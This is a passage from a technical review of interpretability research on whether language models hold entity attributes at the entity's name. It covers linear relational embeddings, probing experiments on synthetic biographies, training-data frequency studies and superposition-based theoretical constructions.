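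A probe may be able to detect this ignorance at the name itself. According to Hochman and colleagues, Gottesman and Geva showed in 2024 that a probe on an entity's last token, in the middle to late layers, can reveal how much a model knows about the entity before the model generates any text. Because such a probe estimates overall knowledge of the entity, it could help explain why readouts fail for a particular person, but not why they fail for mothers and succeed for sports.

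Linear maps can also fail on less familiar entities even when the model knows the answer. OLMo correctly named the capital and the largest city of all 22 countries in the recombination experiment. Nine came from the original dataset, and Rohweder and colleagues added the other 13, which are rarer in text. The LRE for capitals was right for 7 of the 9 original countries but only 5 of the 13 added ones. The LRE for largest cities was right for the same number in each group.

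The LRE's wrong answers were still related to the country. It repeated the country's name for Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam, and gave Geneva for Switzerland. These answers suggest that the state at the name encoded the country and things connected with it, but did not encode the right city strongly enough for the LRE to extract it. The sample is small, though. If rarity had no effect, a gap this large in favour of the original countries would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

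### What a low score can mean

A low score at the name may mean that the attribute is absent there, that the state encodes it nonlinearly, or that the model doesn't know the fact. Only the first supports the view that the model looks up the attribute when asked about it.

Hernandez and colleagues tested only facts the model knew, which can largely rule out ignorance as the reason an attribute is unreadable. GPT-J named the right chief executive for about 90 of 298 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried matched the model's answer more than 6% of the time. Filtering for known facts works less well for the names of people's mothers, because a guess such as "Mary" can count as knowledge when only the first token is checked.

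Rohweder and colleagues scored the LRE against OLMo's own answer, so the LRE is not marked wrong just because OLMo does not know a fact. Its score could still fall if OLMo does not know a father's name and guesses it only at the final token.

The readouts in all three studies are linear, so they can't distinguish an absent attribute from one encoded nonlinearly. Hernandez and colleagues favour the nonlinear explanation for chief executives, and suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer. When they edited the state at the name, GPT-J gave another company's chief executive 31% of the time, another person's father 28% of the time and another person's mother 39% of the time. These results don't settle the question, because such an edit, like a swap of the whole state, may change only which company or person the state identifies and leave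 the lookup to later layers.

A researcher could distinguish the two possibilities by training a probe with a small hidden layer on facts the model knows and testing it on new companies. If the probe identified chief executives at the company name more accurately than the names alone allow, that would show that the model encodes the chief executive there nonlinearly. If it failed there but succeeded at the final token, the model would more likely be retrieving the chief executive only after the query.

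## How training data and capacity affect what is precomputed

Researchers using linear maps can recover a country's capital from a model's activations at the country's name far more easily than they can recover a company's chief executive from activations at the company's name. These studies don't show why, because they used pretrained models, whose training data the researchers didn't control. Finding a cause requires training models on texts that differ in only one respect. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) did this in *Physics of Language Models*, using texts about invented people.

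### Invented biographies

They made up 100,000 people, each with a unique full name, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and the employer's headquarters city. They drew every attribute except the headquarters city independently at random, from lists such as 200 birth cities and 263 employers. A name therefore gives no hint of the person's attributes, which removes the surname cues that complicate probing for facts about real people. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, with wording picked from about 50 templates per attribute.

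Allen-Zhu and Li trained a 12-layer model with 124 million parameters on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and tested it on the other half.

In the simplest version, each person had one biography and the six sentences always came in the same order. The model memorised these texts almost perfectly, predicting the first token of each attribute more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model with 682 million parameters that saw every biography 1,350 times also failed. When each person had five biographies that differed in wording and sentence order, the smaller model answered 96.6% of the questions correctly.

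Allen-Zhu and Li first tested where the models held the facts by running a linear probe on the last layer just before each of six attributes in every biography. The table shows the probe's accuracy at the first of these points, when the model has read only the name and a phrase such as "was born on". Always guessing the most common answer would score 1.5% for employer and 2.5% for birth city.

| Biographies per person | Employer | Birth city | Test questions answered |
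|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | about 2% | 6% | 9.7% |
| One, random order | 21% | 19% | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 6% | 45% | 41% |
| Five, same wording, random orders | 97% | 58% | 70% |
| Five, reworded, random orders | 99.9% | 100% | 96.6% |

The columns do not match exactly, partly because the probe scores are for the first token of the attribute, while the last column counts only complete answers and averages over all six attributes. Most of the 9.7% in the first row comes from birth dates, which always came straight after the name. The model got 33% of them right.

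For the second probe, Allen-Zhu and Li gave the model only a starting token, a full name and an ending token, and trained a linear classifier on the last layer's state at the ending token. The classifier's accuracy rose significantly when the model's training text was reworded and reordered, and across the training sets it closely followed the share of questions the model could answer.

Neither probe is strictly linear, because both also learn a small adjustment to the model's embeddings. But the same probes fail on models trained on one fixed biography per person, so the adjustment alone cannot explain their success. The bare-name probe reads the last layer, one token after the name, so it shows that the name is enough for the model to retrieve the attributes, but not which layer retrieves them.

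The causal mask helps explain why sentence order matters so much. In a fixed-order biography, the employer always comes after the birth date, birth city, university and major. Together these identify the person, so the model can learn to predict the employer from them, and training doesn't require the state at the name to contain the employer. If the order varies, the employer sometimes comes first, and then the model can predict it only from the name.

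Another experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li supports this explanation. They fixed the order within each of three pairs of sentences, such as university before major, and shuffled the pairs. The probe then predicted the second attribute of a pair much better once the first had appeared in the text. Repeating the full name in every sentence also raised the probe's early accuracy. With five reworded biographies in fixed order, accuracy for employer rose from 6% to 98%.

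These results count against the strong claim of on-demand extraction, at least for models like these. If a model could easily go from a person's identity to any memorised fact once asked, the fixed-order model should have answered the questions, but fine-tuning did not teach it to do so. However, a model trained from scratch on single, fixed-order biographies together with questions about half of the people answered 86.6% of the questions about the rest.

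Varied text about some people can also help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and left the original people with one each. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, even though the fine-tuning questions were only about celebrities. The probes showed that the model now tied the original people's attributes more directly to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. A real model may likewise learn from the many texts about famous athletes to attach a sport to an athlete's name, and then do the same for an athlete who appears only once in its training data.

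### How often an entity and its attribute appear together

In real training data, some facts appear in thousands of texts and others in a handful. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether this frequency predicts which relations have good LREs. They searched the roughly 2 trillion tokens used to train two OLMo models and counted how often each entity appeared in the same training sequence as its attribute. For GPT-J, they estimated the counts from whole documents.

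They used 24 factual relations from the standard LRE dataset. They left out the continents of landmarks because 74% of the answers are Antarctica. (This also makes the 92% faithfulness that OLMo's LRE reached on that relation less impressive.)

The main measure was causality, which is how often editing the state at the name through the LRE makes the model give another entity's answer. In the OLMo models, causality had a correlation of 0.82 with the average number of co-occurrences of entity and attribute, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the entity alone and 0.59 for that of the attribute alone.

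In OLMo-7B, average causality exceeded 0.9 for relations whose entities and attributes co-occurred at least about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues checked eight stages of OLMo's training and found that the stage hardly mattered. A relation with very common facts could have a good LRE after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training.

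Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. OLMo-7B still named the right constellation 84% of the time, but causality was only 44%. The model can evidently produce many of these facts without storing them in a form that an LRE can use. Merullo and colleagues do not determine how it does this.

The causality measure has the same weakness as whole-state swaps, since an edit may change only the entity's identity. The study is also correlational, and Merullo and colleagues make no causal claim because that would require retraining large models on altered data.

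Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker relationship in OLMo-3-7B. Across 28 relations, the number of documents that mention both entity and attribute had a Spearman correlation of 0.46 with LRE faithfulness. The correlation was 0.57 for the attribute's frequency alone and 0.14 for the entity's. With so few relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 could easily be chance, and they call these results exploratory. The correlation was higher for their entity lens, at 0.74. The two studies used different models, relations and measures of LRE quality, so the gap between 0.82 and 0.46 has no single obvious cause.

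Attribute frequency may do well partly because it reflects how many entities share an answer. "France" is the answer for many landmarks and people and is also a common word, while most mothers' names are rare and belong to one or two people in the dataset.

For individual facts, frequency and LRE quality are only loosely linked. Merullo and colleagues trained a regression model to predict word counts from LRE scores. Its estimates for attributes were within a factor of ten about 70% of the time, but for co-occurrences it did little better than guessing the average. For example, "Princess Diana" appears 27,094 times in GPT-J's training data, but the regression model estimated 5,826 from the scores for Prince William and 131 from those for Prince Harry.

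### How many attributes fit in one vector

Even if the training text ties every attribute to the name, the state at the name has a fixed length. In the toy transformer whose entity vectors have one block for each of $R$ relations, Ravfogel and colleagues give every possible answer a code made of +1s and −1s. The vector for entity $x$ is then a sum, or superposition, with one component per relation:

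$$s_x = \sum_{r=1}^{R} B_r\, v_{g_r(x)}$$

Here $g_r(x)$ is the entity's value for relation $r$, $v$ is the code of that value, and $B_r$ puts the code into the block of coordinates reserved for $r$.

Take two relations and codes of length two. If "basketball" has the code (1, 1) and "USA" has the code (1, −1), the vector for Michael Jordan is (1, 1, 1, −1). To answer a question, the MLP applies the same function to every entry $v$:

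$$\text{ReLU}(v - p) - \text{ReLU}(-v - p)$$

The penalty $p$ is 0 in the block for the requested relation and at least 2 in the others. The function returns $v$ unchanged when $p = 0$. When $p = 2$, it returns 0 for both +1 and −1, because every number inside a ReLU is then negative. A question about Jordan's sport therefore leaves (1, 1, 0, 0), and adding the two blocks gives (1, 1), the code for basketball. A question about his country leaves (0, 0, 1, −1), and the same addition gives (1, −1).

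The codes must be long enough for the model to tell answers apart. Ravfogel and colleagues show that $6 \log_2 N$ numbers per code are enough for $N$ possible answers. With 4,096 answers, $\log_2 N$ is 12, so each code has 72 numbers. The dot product of a code with itself is 72, and the codes can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most 54. The right answer therefore always scores highest. For 16 relations, the vector needs 16 × 72 = 1,152 numbers, plus one that the model uses to represent which relation the question asks about.

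| Entities | Relations | Length of vector | Entity-relation pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 16 | 1,153 | 65,536 |
| 8,192 | 16 | 1,249 | 131,072 |
| 4,096 | 32 | 2,305 | 131,072 |

The last column matters for the rival design, in which the MLP stores the facts and its width grows with the number of pairs. In the superposition design, doubling the number of relations almost doubles the length of the vector, while doubling the number of entities lengthens it only slightly.

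Every additional kind of fact takes up space in every entity's vector, which may be one reason why a model might hold some attributes at a name and not others. The same formula suggests that attributes with few possible values take up less space. A code for one of three sports needs about 10 numbers, compared with 72 for one of 4,096 mothers. This is an extrapolation, because Ravfogel and colleagues do not analyse such mixtures of attributes, but it fits how easily probes find an athlete's sport.

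### What small transformers learn

Training might not lead to the solution that a construction shows is possible, so Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts covering 4,096 entities and up to 16 relations. Training could change the entities' vectors in half of the runs. In the rest, the vectors stayed frozen at random values, so the facts had to be stored in the other weights.

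With learned vectors, the models recalled every fact at lengths of 128 and above, whatever the number of relations. With frozen vectors, they needed a length of at least 512 to recall every fact for 16 relations. Learned vectors also worked at lengths far below the 1,153 numbers in the construction, which Ravfogel and colleagues designed to keep the proof simple rather than the vectors short.

A second series of runs fixed the number of relations at 8 and varied the number of entities from 128 to 32,768. When the vectors were learned, the shortest vector that gave 95% accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of entities. When the vectors were frozen, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of entities if the MLP had a fixed width, and to the square root of that number if the MLP could also widen.

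When the entities' learned vectors were long enough, linear maps recovered nearly every attribute from them for entities the maps had not been fitted on. On frozen vectors, the maps scored at chance, even in models that answered every question correctly. Whether training could change the entities' vectors therefore alone determines which of the two claims describes these models.

Ravfogel and colleagues also replaced all the facts with new random ones. They calculated new entity vectors to encode these facts and left the rest of the trained model unchanged. The model still answered a substantial share of the new questions correctly, so its MLP must have learned to select an attribute from whatever facts the vector encodes.

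When the vectors were too short, the models tended to give the right entity's value for the wrong relation. With 16 relations and vectors of length 48, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were of this kind, compared with 0.37% expected from random errors. On these errors, the correct answer typically ranked third out of 4,096. In a frozen model with similar accuracy, only 39% of errors were of this kind.

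Such mistakes may be harder to notice in real models. In the experiment, every relation drew its answers from the same pool, whereas the answer to a real question about someone's sport can't be a city. If the same crowding occurs in a pretrained model, it is more likely to appear between relations with the same kind of answer, such as someone's birthplace and place of work. Ravfogel and colleagues have not tested this.

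### Facts that take more than one step

Some questions combine relations, such as "Who is the mother of his wife?" With 16 relations, there are 16 × 16 = 256 possible two-step questions about each person and 4,096 three-step questions. To have all the answers ready at the name, the vector must hold a code for each. At 72 numbers per code, that takes 18,432 numbers for two steps and 294,912 for three, while each state in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560. The required length grows as $R^k \log N$ for $k$ steps.

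Precomputing these answers also wastes space, because the wife's vector already contains her mother. A model can avoid this by retrieving one fact at a time. In a second construction, one layer's MLP looks up the husband's wife, and a later layer's MLP looks up her mother. The vectors stay short, but the MLP's width again grows with $N \times R$, and the second lookup happens only after the model has read the question. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that a model answering in a single pass cannot generally have both short vectors and a narrow MLP, although their lower bound is loose for vectors of intermediate length.

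Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate results, avoids the trade-off. Once the model has written the wife's name, it has her vector and can read her mother from it. One layer is then enough for any number of steps, and the vector's length only has to be on the order of $R \log N + k$.

In tests with 2,048 entities and vectors of length 256, one-layer models that wrote out the intermediate answers were almost perfect, even with four steps and 16 relations. The accuracy of models that didn't write them out fell sharply as the number of steps and relations increased. These models had to answer every possible combination. A pretrained model could still precompute a few composed facts that its training text states often, as if each were a single relation.

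### From one layer to a pretrained model

The saving in MLP weights depends on each entity having its own row in the embedding table. Most models have no such row for "Michael Jordan" because the name is more than one token. The early layers have to build his vector, so the facts about him must be in those layers' weights, and the superposition can describe only the vector they produce.

On this view, the state at the name can still hold only a limited number of attributes, but there is no saving in weights. The limit could be less strict than in a one-layer model, because later layers can read the name's state at several depths and no single state has to hold every attribute.

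Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a one-layer model on about 184,000 natural-language sentences about people, companies, buildings, films and programming languages. It completed 99.4% of a large sample of them correctly. A linear map predicted the first token of the attribute for 71% of new entities when applied to the embeddings, but for only 52% when applied after the model's single layer. The drop is probably due to the same next-word effect that lowers probe scores in the last layers of larger models. In a similar experiment where each entity was a single token, the map succeeded more than 97% of the time. So the way the tokenizer splits a real name may partly explain why information seems to be missing there.

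In pretrained models, linear probes can read many attributes at the entity's name. That fits the theory, but Ravfogel and colleagues used interventions to demonstrate the selection mechanism only in their synthetic models. Those models learned random, equally frequent facts, while real facts are correlated and vary widely in frequency. The theory therefore cannot explain why co-occurrence matters, or predict which attributes a model would leave out when its vectors have too few dimensions to hold them all.
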